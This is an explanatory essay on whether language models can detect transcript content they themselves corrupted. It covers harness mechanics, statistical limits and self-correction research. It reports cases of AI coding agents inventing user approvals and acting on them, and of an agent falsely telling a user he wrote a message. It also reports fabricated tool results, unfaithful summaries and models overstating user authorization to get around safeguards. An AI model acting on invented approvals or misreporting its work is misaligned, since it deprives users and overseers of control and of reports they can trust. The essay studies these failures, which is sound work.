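# Why language models cannot reliably audit their own transcript for content they corrupted

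## What a transcript is and how a model corrupts its own

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, and so do coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. These systems sometimes make up a fact, misquote a file or act on an instruction that nobody gave. A user who suspects such an error will usually ask the model about it. The model then has little to consult except the transcript, which records, in order, the session's instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, and the results of the tools it ran. The model wrote much of that text itself. Self-corrupted content is text the model wrote that misstates what somebody said, found or did. A self-audit is the model's inspection of its own transcript for such content, without any other evidence.

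### One stream of text

A language model receives the messages in a chat as a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that every such model, with or without chat training, simply continues that sequence. A chat template is the set of formatting rules that turns a conversation into the sequence. It places a marker at the start and end of each message and, beside the opening marker, a role that labels who produced the message, such as user, assistant (the model) or tool. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

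In most modern systems, the role markers are special tokens that nobody can produce by typing the same characters into a message. A model could therefore tell who sent any piece of text by finding the last marker before it and reading the role beside that marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a very small network could follow this rule, but they found that models also judge who is speaking by the style and content of the text.

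The model keeps no memory of the session between replies. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers' software must by default send the full conversation with every request, including Claude's earlier replies as assistant messages. The model therefore receives its own earlier replies as input, just as it receives the user's messages. Developers can also include assistant messages that Claude never wrote.

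A special case of this is prefill, text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the Latin name of the ant and offers three options, the developer starts Claude's answer with "The answer is (", and Claude adds the letter C. The developer and Claude each wrote part of the sentence, but the transcript labels all of it as Claude's. Some models do not accept a prefill at the end of the conversation, and Anthropic's interface returns an error for those models.

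The harness is the ordinary software that assembles all this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model writes a message for the user. When the user replies, the harness sends the whole record again with the assistant's last message added.

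Codex also puts some text that the user did not type into the chat under the user role, such as a note giving the current folder and the type of command shell. A "user" label therefore shows that the harness put the text under that role, usually but not always because a person sent it.

The context is the part of the transcript, or of what has replaced it, that the model can read when it writes its next words. Its size is limited. When a session outgrows that limit, the harness may use compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter version, often a summary that the model itself writes.

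### Messages that nobody sent

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a failure from January 2026 involving Anthropic's coding agent. The programmer Gareth Dwyer had for months been running Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, and he had shown it how to publish some of his websites. He asked it to run a local preview of an article and list the five worst typos or errors in the draft. It listed five bad ones, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Dwyer had not sent that message, but Claude Code acted on it and published the article with the typos.

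Dwyer asked Claude whether it had really just done that. Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and offered to fix all five typos. It fixed them and republished the article, so the harm was slight. But its answer about authorship was wrong, even though a self-audit should have been easy: the disputed message was recent and short, and Dwyer had asked about it directly.

In a second, more harmless case from the same days, Claude failed to complete a search for cheap flights and asked Dwyer whether to rerun it for the missing routes. Claude then answered in Dwyer's voice, writing "That's enough, thanks!", picking out the Amsterdam–Johannesburg fares at $875 as the best deal, and saying he would check another site by hand for the Paris route. Claude had invented not only Dwyer's permission to stop but also an opinion and a plan.

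Edward James Young reported something similar in April, in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026). Young and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it would write an unprompted message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it. In some of these messages it requested a change to how it did the monitoring, which it then made. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, 4.7.

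One reply to Young's post describes a case similar to Dwyer's. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes, meaning to save them to the project's history. After a notice that a background task had finished, the words "Yes, please commit" appeared, with a further instruction about a default setting. The user stopped the agent and said that they had not typed that. This time Claude agreed, called it strange that the message had appeared to come from the user, and said it would disregard it. Because the user had already supplied the answer, this does not show that Claude audited its transcript successfully. Claude would likely have given the same reply whether it had checked the record or taken the user's word for it. It also did not say who had written the message, which an audit needed to establish.

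### A fault in the harness or in the model

Dwyer at first blamed the harness. In his follow-up that April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), he supposed that Claude Code was somehow labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, and that this was why Claude was so sure. If he was right, the harness sent the sentence about the typos back to the model labelled "user", and Claude's denial was consistent with that incorrect label.

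The rival explanation is that the model is at fault. Before its chat training, a model learns to continue text of every kind, including both sides of a dialogue. It normally ends its turn with the closing marker, and the harness then waits for a person. If it doesn't stop after a question like "Shall I commit this?", an answer is a likely continuation. One person who replied to Young argued that Claude had lost track of the tags that separate the speakers and was writing as though inside the user's turn, but admitted to having no idea how that would happen. On this account, the label is correct and the context contains evidence of who wrote the text, but the model misreads it.

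Evidence from other products mostly favours the second explanation. After Dwyer's follow-up spread on the forum Hacker News, readers reported the same problem with other interfaces and other companies' models, including ChatGPT, and Dwyer added a note that the harness might not be to blame after all. He also relayed an observation that the mix-ups seem to happen when a conversation nears its context limit. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with its own harness, described the fault in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. Claude Opus 4.7 had offered several options, a message choosing option B appeared that the user had not sent, and the agent proceeded with that option.

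Cursor's staff confirmed two separate bugs in that session. The editor was adding "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." after complete replies, so the harness was inserting text that appeared to come from the user, much as Dwyer had imagined. The second bug was that the model copied into its own output the tags that Cursor puts around a user's message. Staff later wrote that newer versions had made the first bug much rarer, and that they were still tracking the second. Bolt, a service that builds web applications, also had trouble with Opus 4.7 producing messages in the style of system notices, which it described to customers as a formatting issue in the model's output.

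Three products with different harnesses are unlikely to share one labelling bug, so the model probably writes most of these messages. Dwyer's case remains open because his screenshots show what Claude Code displayed, and only the stored request would show which role the harness had given the sentence.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a cause for what happened to Dwyer in January. In April 2026 it described several faults in Claude Code, including a harness bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but that bug arose in late March and so cannot explain Dwyer's case. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the root cause.

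The nearest thing to a fix came in a release that Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) dates to about 7 or 8 July. According to Anthropic's release notes, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent will not act on approvals fabricated in the transcript. This fits the "Yes, please commit" case, where such a notice arrived in place of a person's answer. It would not help when an agent invents a message without any notice, as Claude Code may have done with Dwyer's typos. Anthropic's stated aim was also only to stop the agent from acting on invented approvals, a smaller goal than stopping the model from writing them.

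Newer models may corrupt their own transcripts less often. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from later in 2026, as less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs" or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. The company's monitoring still caught rare cases in which the model got around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

### Five kinds of corruption

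Invented messages are the most startling way for a model to corrupt its own transcript, but there are at least four others.

- A false statement: Claude told Dwyer that the deploy message was his, and that claim then stood in the session for later turns to build on.
- An invented speaker: Claude Code wrote "Human:" followed by an instruction, and then obeyed it.
- A misreported tool result or quotation: Claude Opus 4.8 reported the output of commands that had never run, according to user complaints that *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects.
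- An unfaithful summary: Claude Code's summaries recorded partial output from commands that had timed out as confirmed results, as *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents.
- A damaged file or log: an agent alters the file in which the harness stores the session, something that Anthropic began to block in Claude Code's automatic mode with the July release.

The evidence for the misreported tool results is fairly weak, because the person who collected the complaints also sells a handbook on the problem. The mechanism is plausible, though. Claude Code can run several commands at once, and if one fails, the harness may cancel the rest, leaving empty slots where their output would have gone. The model sometimes makes up the output that should have been there. In one of the complaints it also invented a user instruction, so these kinds of corruption can occur together.

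For an audit, these kinds of corruption differ mainly in whether the original survives. When a model makes a false statement, invents a speaker or misreports a tool result, it adds text to a transcript that still holds the genuine messages and the empty slot, so a careful reader could compare them. An unfaithful summary replaces the text it summarizes, and a damaged log may have no intact copy. In the case of the timed-out commands, the model treated the summary as fact in later sessions and did not run the commands again.

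### Three questions and four views

A person who asks "Did you make that up?" may want to know whether a statement is true, who wrote it, or whether it is what originally stood at that point in the transcript. The answers can differ. In Anthropic's prefill example, the completed answer is true, because ants do belong to the family Formicidae, and the text hasn't changed since the model produced its letter, but the assistant label attributes the whole sentence to the model, which produced only that letter. Claude's instruction to itself to deploy may have remained unaltered in the session, but the problem was that Claude had written it. A summary might be correctly labeled as the model's own work and still misstate what the original contained.

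A model can detect some false statements in its transcript, so saying that it *cannot* audit the transcript for truth is too strong. It can redo a sum, detect a conflict between two of its statements, or identify a claim as false from its training. None of these checks requires identifying who wrote the words. Dwyer's agent easily identified the typos as typos.

Authorship is harder to determine. Role labels are evidence, but a harness can get them wrong and a model can misread them. Researchers have to test whether style, or some trace inside the model, can make up for those errors. Originality also needs testing, because a clumsy alteration may leave contradictions in the context, but a smooth one may leave no evidence there. The claim that models cannot reliably judge authorship or originality is therefore a hypothesis.

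There are four views of what a self-audit can achieve. The most pessimistic is that a transcript cannot show its own corruption, because the suspect text is also the only evidence. The second is that models already have some ability to audit themselves, which the right prompt or training brings out. The third is that a model carries internal evidence of what it wrote, in the numerical states it computes as it reads. The fourth, most typical of engineering, is that only a record the model did not write and cannot change can settle what was said and done.

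## The view that a transcript cannot show its own corruption

Suppose a session contains the line "User: please deploy". The user may have typed it, or the model may have written it and the harness stored it under the user's label. If nothing else differs, the transcript is identical in both cases. An audit based only on the transcript therefore gives the same verdict in both, and must be wrong in one of them. A model's replies usually involve some chance, but that doesn't help, because each verdict has the same probability in both cases. A larger model or a better prompt would not help either, because it would still be auditing identical transcripts.

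The argument requires the transcripts to match completely, including their role labels, so it applies to Dwyer's typos only if Claude Code stored the order to deploy as a user message.

Two papers prove similar results about truth. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a personal archive with digital signatures, which show that someone vouched for the exact text signed. Two possible worlds can have the same keys and the same signed statement, with the statement true in one and false in the other because the signer was mistaken. A program that checks only the signed statement behaves identically in both worlds, so it cannot be guaranteed to judge correctly in both.

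*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses the example of a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model whose only information is the question responds with the same probabilities in both cases, so it cannot respond correctly more than half the time in both.

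Neither proof is about authorship. Replacing "true" with "written by the user" in Alpay and Alpay's proof gives the argument about "please deploy", but that step is an inference and not a published theorem.

Mason and Anand also show that training cannot always remove the problem. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check a citation, the supervisor rewards it equally whether or not the source exists, so the model cannot learn the difference from those rewards. They limit this result to supervisors who check answers with limited resources while a system is in use, since people who prepare training examples in advance can look up the truth. Similarly, a developer with an accurate log of who typed what could train a model to judge authorship, but the model could learn to use only the differences that appear in transcripts.

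### The best possible accuracy

Identical transcripts are an extreme case. A model's imitation of a user will usually differ somewhat from what the user would have written, and an audit can exploit the difference. Balakrishnan (2019), in lecture notes for a statistics course, gives the exact limit by means of a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws a sample from one source for heads or from another for tails, and shows it to a player, who must name the source. For an audit, the samples are transcripts and the sources are the two histories, which the coin makes equally likely. The player's best possible accuracy is then:

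1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts that the two histories produce. Each history has some probability of producing a transcript in a given set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible sets. If 70% of model-written messages and 50% of user-typed ones contained "please", and no other feature separated them better, TV would be 0.2 and the best audit would be right 60% of the time. The best audit can only guess when TV is 0 and is always right when TV is 1.

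This limit follows from the definition of TV. An audit outputs "the model" for some set of transcripts and "the user" for all others. Its accuracy is half the probability that a model-written transcript is in the set, plus half the probability that a user-typed one is not. That equals 1/2 plus half the difference between the set's probabilities under the two histories, and TV is the largest such difference for any set. The likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit by outputting "the model" whenever the transcript is more probable if the model wrote the message than if the user typed it.

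The University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) gives an equivalent definition of total variation (TV) as the smallest possible chance that two paired draws, one from each source, differ. If the TV is 0.2, one could pair model-written transcripts with user-typed ones so that four in five pairs are identical.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues applied the same quantity to the detection of AI-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They proved an upper limit on the performance of even the best detector, which falls as the distance between human and machine text shrinks, and warned that better models may shrink that distance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics, because the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the detector gets more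 independent samples from the same source. Detection therefore depends heavily on the amount of disputed text, and a detector has far less to work with in a two-word message such as "please deploy" than in an essay of hundreds of words.

### Why stored internal states add nothing

A language model keeps no separate memory of having written a sentence. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, turns each token into lists of numbers, layer by layer. The software that runs the model stores some of these numbers, known as the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. Zhang (2026) explains in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* that for a given model, the stored numbers are a fixed function of the text. Each token's entry depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the cache holds no information beyond the text itself. In a small test on the open model Qwen3-4B, Zhang found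 that loading the stored numbers and recomputing them produced the same next 24 tokens, with only tiny rounding differences in the underlying scores.

The same tokens therefore produce the same states, whoever wrote them. When a model writes, it computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and that token goes back in as input, with no other record of the choice. The same token at the same place in a user's message gives the model the same input. This is also an inference, since Zhang writes about compute requirements and doesn't discuss authorship, but it relies only on how transformers work.

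A model's internal states can still make information easier to use. Mason and Anand measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens and low when it favors a few. Entropy separated correct answers from fabrications with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and did better than any feature they took from the text alone. A person can't see entropy by reading the text, so reporting it helps a supervisor. But the model computes entropy from the tokens, so anyone who ran the same model on the same text would get the same figure.

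Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply a related standard to claims that models can inspect their own states. To count as evidence, a correct answer must depend on something in the states that nobody could recover from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own states, and found that classifiers given only the input did equally well.

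The states stop matching the text in two situations. In the first, somebody alters the states directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that overwriting the states a model had stored for the user's question reversed its verdict on whether its answer contained a prefill, although the text had not changed. The altered states contain something that the text lacks. But Singh and colleagues found that three open models could not reliably tell interference with their states from manipulation of their input.

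In the second situation, the software keeps states that the model computed from text that has since been deleted. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) points out that the states stored for a reply depend on whether the model's earlier reasoning was present when they were computed. A leftover trace of deleted reasoning could in principle help a model recognize its own reply. According to Zhang, however, production servers reuse states only where two requests begin with identical tokens. Such a server has to recompute everything after the deleted text.

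In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim that a model's own errors leave a special internal trace. They propose this to explain the self-correction blind spot, in which a model fails to correct an error in its own output but corrects the same error when someone else presents it. In their theory, an outside error enters the model as a fixed token, while the model's own error spreads through its states as a disturbance. But the model's own error also enters as a fixed token at the next step.

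Their mathematics is also doubtful. They derive a threshold that a prompt such as "Wait" must exceed to remove the blind spot, but by their formula the threshold is zero or negative wherever the blind spot exists, so practically any added word would work. The blind spot can be explained without a hidden trace, because moving an error from the assistant's turn to the user's changes the role label, which is part of the text.

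### Text that the model finds likely

A model's own writing is the hardest kind for it to identify as suspect. A model chooses each token to fit the text so far, and *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) notes that this fit also makes the token easy to predict. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions. Each model was most certain about the next word when reading its own answer. An audit that looks for odd passages will therefore tend to find text that somebody pasted in before it finds text that the model invented.

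If real users are less predictable than a model's imitation of them, a perfect auditor could treat a very predictable user message as slightly suspicious. How much this helps depends on how much the imitations differ from real messages. Researchers have measured that difference because they use models to play users in tests.

Real and simulated users differ greatly in their behavior as a whole. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier told them apart with about 95% to more than 99% accuracy, depending on which model was used for the simulation. If half of the examples were real, 95% accuracy implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.9.

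A single message is harder to judge. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used GPT-5 to predict the user's last message in real conversations from the messages before it. A judge model then scored the real and invented versions for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of 998 pairs, lower in 11.8%, and tied in the rest. An agent that answers its own question creates a similar situation, except that an auditor has only one version to judge, while the study had both to compare.

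People vary widely in how well they detect simulated users. Four annotators in *SWE-Together* (2026) mistook a coding agent's simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgments, statistically no different from guessing. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators spotted imitations by general-purpose models more than 98% of the time, but scored 49.5% against a model trained for the task. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) also found that classifiers detect imitations that people miss. Its explanation is that each simulated conversation can be plausible by itself even when the whole set is unlike real conversations. An auditor judging one disputed message has no such set to examine. None of these studies asked a model about a message it had invented earlier in the same session, so they show only how much evidence might be available to it.

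### The odds for "please deploy"

The formula assumes that the two histories are equally likely, but in practice invented user messages are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote 2 of every 1,000 messages labeled as the user's, and that "please deploy" is twice as common among the model's inventions as among real messages. The likelihood ratio is then 2.

Suppose that out of 100,000 messages with the user's label, the model wrote 200 and users typed 99,800. If 2% of the model's messages and 1% of the users' messages read "please deploy", the model wrote 4 of these and users typed 998. The probability that the model wrote any given "please deploy" message is then 4 in 1,002, or about 0.4%.

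An ideal auditor that knew all this would attribute every "please deploy" to the user. It would be right 99.6% of the time but would never catch one that the model had invented. If the message were labeled "user", such an auditor would give Dwyer the same denial Claude did, but without Claude's certainty.

Clumsy text that doesn't match the way the user writes gives an auditor much stronger evidence. Suppose the message contains a stray formatting tag of the kind that Cursor's agent copied into its output, and such tags are 500 times as common in invented messages as in real ones. The probability that the model wrote the message is then about 50%. To be 95% sure, the auditor would need a ratio of about 9,500.

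*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports a similar gap between clumsy and smooth text for false instructions planted in conversations. The paper's filters stopped every instruction with a telltale format, but instructions reworded to avoid that format succeeded 47.7% to 49.5% of the time, about as often as with no filter. Established defenses that search for suspicious patterns also flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. If 2 sessions in 1,000 contained an invention, a detector with a 35% false-alarm rate would flag about 349 sessions without one and at most 2 with one.

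The starting probability depends heavily on the setting. *AgentAM* (2026) tests an agent that advises on 3D printing metal parts. When the developers removed its tools but left its instructions to use them, the model never reported in 725 runs that the tools were missing, and in 17.5% of the runs it wrote a made-up tool result and presented the numbers as genuine. With a neutral prompt, it wrote no imitation tool calls, but 5% of its answers to requests for figures presented the figures as the output of a model or database. An auditor that started from 17.5% would reach about 30% with evidence that had a likelihood ratio of 2, and 99% with a ratio of 500. A harness that reported the missing tools would therefore improve the audit more than a closer reading of the text.

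A user's denial also makes it more likely that a message was invented. People rarely deny a message they have just sent, so a denial may be hundreds or thousands of times as likely if the message was invented as if it was real. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the 0.4% probability that "please deploy" was invented rises to 80%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the user's memory rather than from the model's inspection of its transcript.

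### What escapes the argument

The argument is weaker when the two histories would produce different transcripts, or when the audit can use knowledge from outside the disputed text. So a model can still catch contradictions, redo arithmetic and check claims against what it learned in training. For example, if a test program reported 3 failures and the model later wrote that all tests had passed, the transcript contains both statements.

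Redundant copies help only if they have separate origins. If a model misreads a file and then repeats the misreading in five summaries, the transcript contains six matching statements, but Alpay and Alpay's method of tracing each record back to its sources would count them as one. They add that even separate sources can share an error, and that a gap in the recorded sources can make copies look independent. But if the harness printed the same file twice, the second printing would be a real check on anything the model had written about the first.

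Most of these checks can show whether a statement is true but not who wrote it. A wrong sum may be the user's own mistake, and a message that matches what the user wanted may still be the model's invention. Contradictions are sometimes evidence of who wrote a message. "Please deploy" is suspicious if the user wrote ten minutes earlier that nothing should go live before Friday, but the user may have changed their mind.

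Corruption can also leave no contradiction. Giovanny and colleagues spread a false premise over several passages, each harmless on its own, and none of their checks flagged it. These methods also cannot detect what a summary deletes, because the audit has nothing left to compare.

Developers could deliberately make the two histories easier to tell apart by making the model's text recognizable. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes small models whose choices among interchangeable words form a statistical pattern that reflects the intermediate results of a calculation. The demonstration covers only simple arithmetic with a limited vocabulary, and according to the paper, a separate authenticated record is simpler and stronger where one can be stored. Such patterns are also fragile. Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate for one kind of hidden pattern from 99.3% to 9.7%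 by having another model paraphrase the text repeatedly. A two-word message would also have little room for a pattern.

### Thompson's compiler

Computer scientists have known for decades that a system can corrupt the means of inspecting it. The classic example is a backdoor that Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The backdoor was in a compiler, the program that translates human-written source code into the binary code a machine runs.

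Thompson first changed the C compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a second password, known to him, that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change. But the compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next. Thompson added a second change that made the compiler recognize its own source and reinsert both changes. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source would still contain the backdoor, with "no trace in source anywhere".

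A programmer who checked the source and then rebuilt the compiler would have rebuilt it with the corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking can protect a user from untrusted code. A model auditing its transcript is in a similar position, because it partly wrote the record and reads it with the same habits that produced the error. The comparison is imperfect because Thompson designed his backdoor to stay hidden, whereas a model's errors are usually accidental and often clumsy. His backdoor also remained in the binary, where somebody with other tools could look for it, but a model may have only the transcript.

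According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes that relays accounts of the episode, a flaw made the backdoored compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Someone in another Unix group noticed, and the group rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, unknowingly removing the backdoor. A margin note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture cites a more systematic countermeasure from a later doctoral dissertation. The inspector builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to build the source again, and compares the new binary with the suspect one. The method works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor.

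## The view that models can audit themselves if prompted or trained to

Many errors in a transcript can be detected from the text itself, such as a wrong sum or a claim that contradicts an earlier tool result. The argument from identical transcripts does not apply to these errors, yet models often leave them uncorrected. On the more optimistic view, models are able to find these errors but don't apply that ability to their own text, and the right prompt or further training can change that.

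### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers first approached the question by asking models to improve their own answers. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a method in which one model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, repeating the cycle until it meets a stopping rule. Self-Refine improved answers on some tasks, which suggested that a model could detect faults in a finished text that it had not avoided while writing.

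Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information and so must first audit it. Models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems, and sometimes their accuracy fell. According to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, some of the gains in earlier work had also depended on the answer key. An experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can let a model revise only those, so that revision never spoils a right answer, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do this.

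*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no work in which a prompted model successfully corrected its errors using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Kamoi's team and others attributed the problem to the difficulty of finding errors. Tyen and colleagues reported that models could fix a mistake when given its location but could not find it themselves.

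That is bad news for self-audit, which consists of finding errors. But it leaves open why models fail to find them.

### The same error in two places

A model that does not correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own turn already begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, a lack of arithmetic knowledge cannot explain the failure.

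Tsui measured this gap, the self-correction blind spot, as:

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is how often the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's turn and 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%, because the second figure is 65% lower than the first. A model that recovers equally often from both has a blind spot of 0.

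The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model inserted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with real errors from language models' solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few commercial models that allowed prefill. On logic and object-tracking tasks, the blind spot averaged 62.8%.

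Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view, because "Wait" contains no information about the problem and so can only have brought out knowledge that was already in the model.

Tsui attributes this to training on examples in which nobody makes a mistake and then fixes it. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones. In five widely used collections of training conversations, the typical example contained none of the words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "Hmm". In contrast, two collections of text written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example.

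To test the explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning collections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. The improvement carried over to mathematical problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which has an optional reasoning mode, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with the mode off, 84.3% with it on, and 86.8% with it off and "Wait" added.

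A model with a small blind spot can still miss most errors, both its own and the user's. On the hardest problems, the Llama model that Tsui trained recovered from 23.2% of errors in its own turn and 29.5% of those in the user's.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. On average, their internal states differed in a consistent way depending on whether an error was in the user's turn or their own. Shifting the states toward the "user's error" side made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the states in this way, so it seems to work differently, perhaps because the word often comes just before a correction in ordinary writing.

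The disturbance theory of Petrova and Vejsiu does not improve on this explanation. In their theory, a number called the spectral radius measures whether the disturbance from an error grows as the model writes, and the blind spot exists wherever that number is 1 or more. The paper explains the success of "Wait" by assuming a value of 0.95, but under its own theory there is no blind spot to remove at that value. Its theorem also states that the effect of such words must be larger than a threshold, but the algebra behind that threshold shows that the effect must be smaller. The paper reports a blind spot of 64.5% for uncorrected output across its four text models, which is exactly Tsui's figure, but its separate measurements for those models average about 36%.

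Tsui's follow-up poses a more serious problem for the optimistic view. In the main experiment, Tsui had inserted the errors by prefill. The follow-up instead used errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, whoever made them, and "Wait" would not help with those. The headline figure of 64.5% therefore measures how strongly the role label affects correction, and is weak evidence of how many of a model's natural mistakes an audit could recover.

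### Moving a claim out of the model's thoughts

In Tsui's comparison, moving an error into the user's message changed its label and also gave the model a new turn in which to respond. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes more carefully in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the block that holds a model's own thoughts, then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the comparison conditions, they repeated the wrong step, character for character, as a user message, as a calculator's output, or as an entry in a "memory" block among the system's instructions.

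Llama-3.3-70B did not point out the error in any of 30 mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's thoughts, but did so in 86.7% of them when the memory block contained a copy. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70%. An outside label raised the rate by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the best label in each of those 10 added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repeating the step inside the model's thoughts added only 6.7 points, which could have been chance, so drawing attention to the step does not explain most of the effect.

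The experiment also included prompts that a suspicious user might write, but these were a poor way to bring out the ability. Telling Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered how often it correctly identified the step with the error from 16.7% to 3.3%, and a warning about its intermediate arithmetic lowered the rate to zero. Asking it to restate and verify each result raised the rate only to 23.3%.

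In most of these failures, the model silently recomputed the correct result and never mentioned the wrong step, which is why the relabeling hardly changed the final answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat a passage of their own thoughts as something they could name and reject. Correcting the error silently is good enough for a person who only wants the right total, but it fails as an audit when someone asks "Did you make that up?", because the false statement remains in the transcript and isn't marked as false.

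These results come from small samples of problems that the researchers selected because the models had failed to correct the errors unprompted. The researchers also knew which step was wrong and showed it to the model, whereas a model auditing its own transcript has to find the error first. The labels can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim. When an instruction told Qwen to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it, the share of problems in which it adopted the false claim rose from 3.3% to 70%.

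The effect of the label resembles self-attribution bias, in which a model judges an action safer or more correct because the action appears in the model's own turn. The effect is also one reason to use fresh-context review, in which a new session receives the work as if it were somebody else's.

### Training for correction and for confession

If the habit comes from training, developers can try to train a better one. One method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a version called SCoRe, which trains a model over two attempts at the same problem.

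With the obvious method, ordinary reinforcement learning over several attempts, the model learned not to correct its answers at all. This is probably because a model can earn full reward on both attempts by getting the first one right and repeating it, so training gives little incentive to learn to correct mistakes. SCoRe does not pass the reward for the second attempt back to the first. When the researchers tried passing part of it back in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still made no corrections.

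In the paper's next experiment, models revised their answers to a set of competition mathematics problems over ten attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash without this training never did better than its first attempt. A model trained on examples of corrections stopped improving after its second attempt. The SCoRe model kept improving slightly after its second attempt, then leveled off. Training can therefore make intrinsic correction work where prompting did not, though attempts after the second added little.

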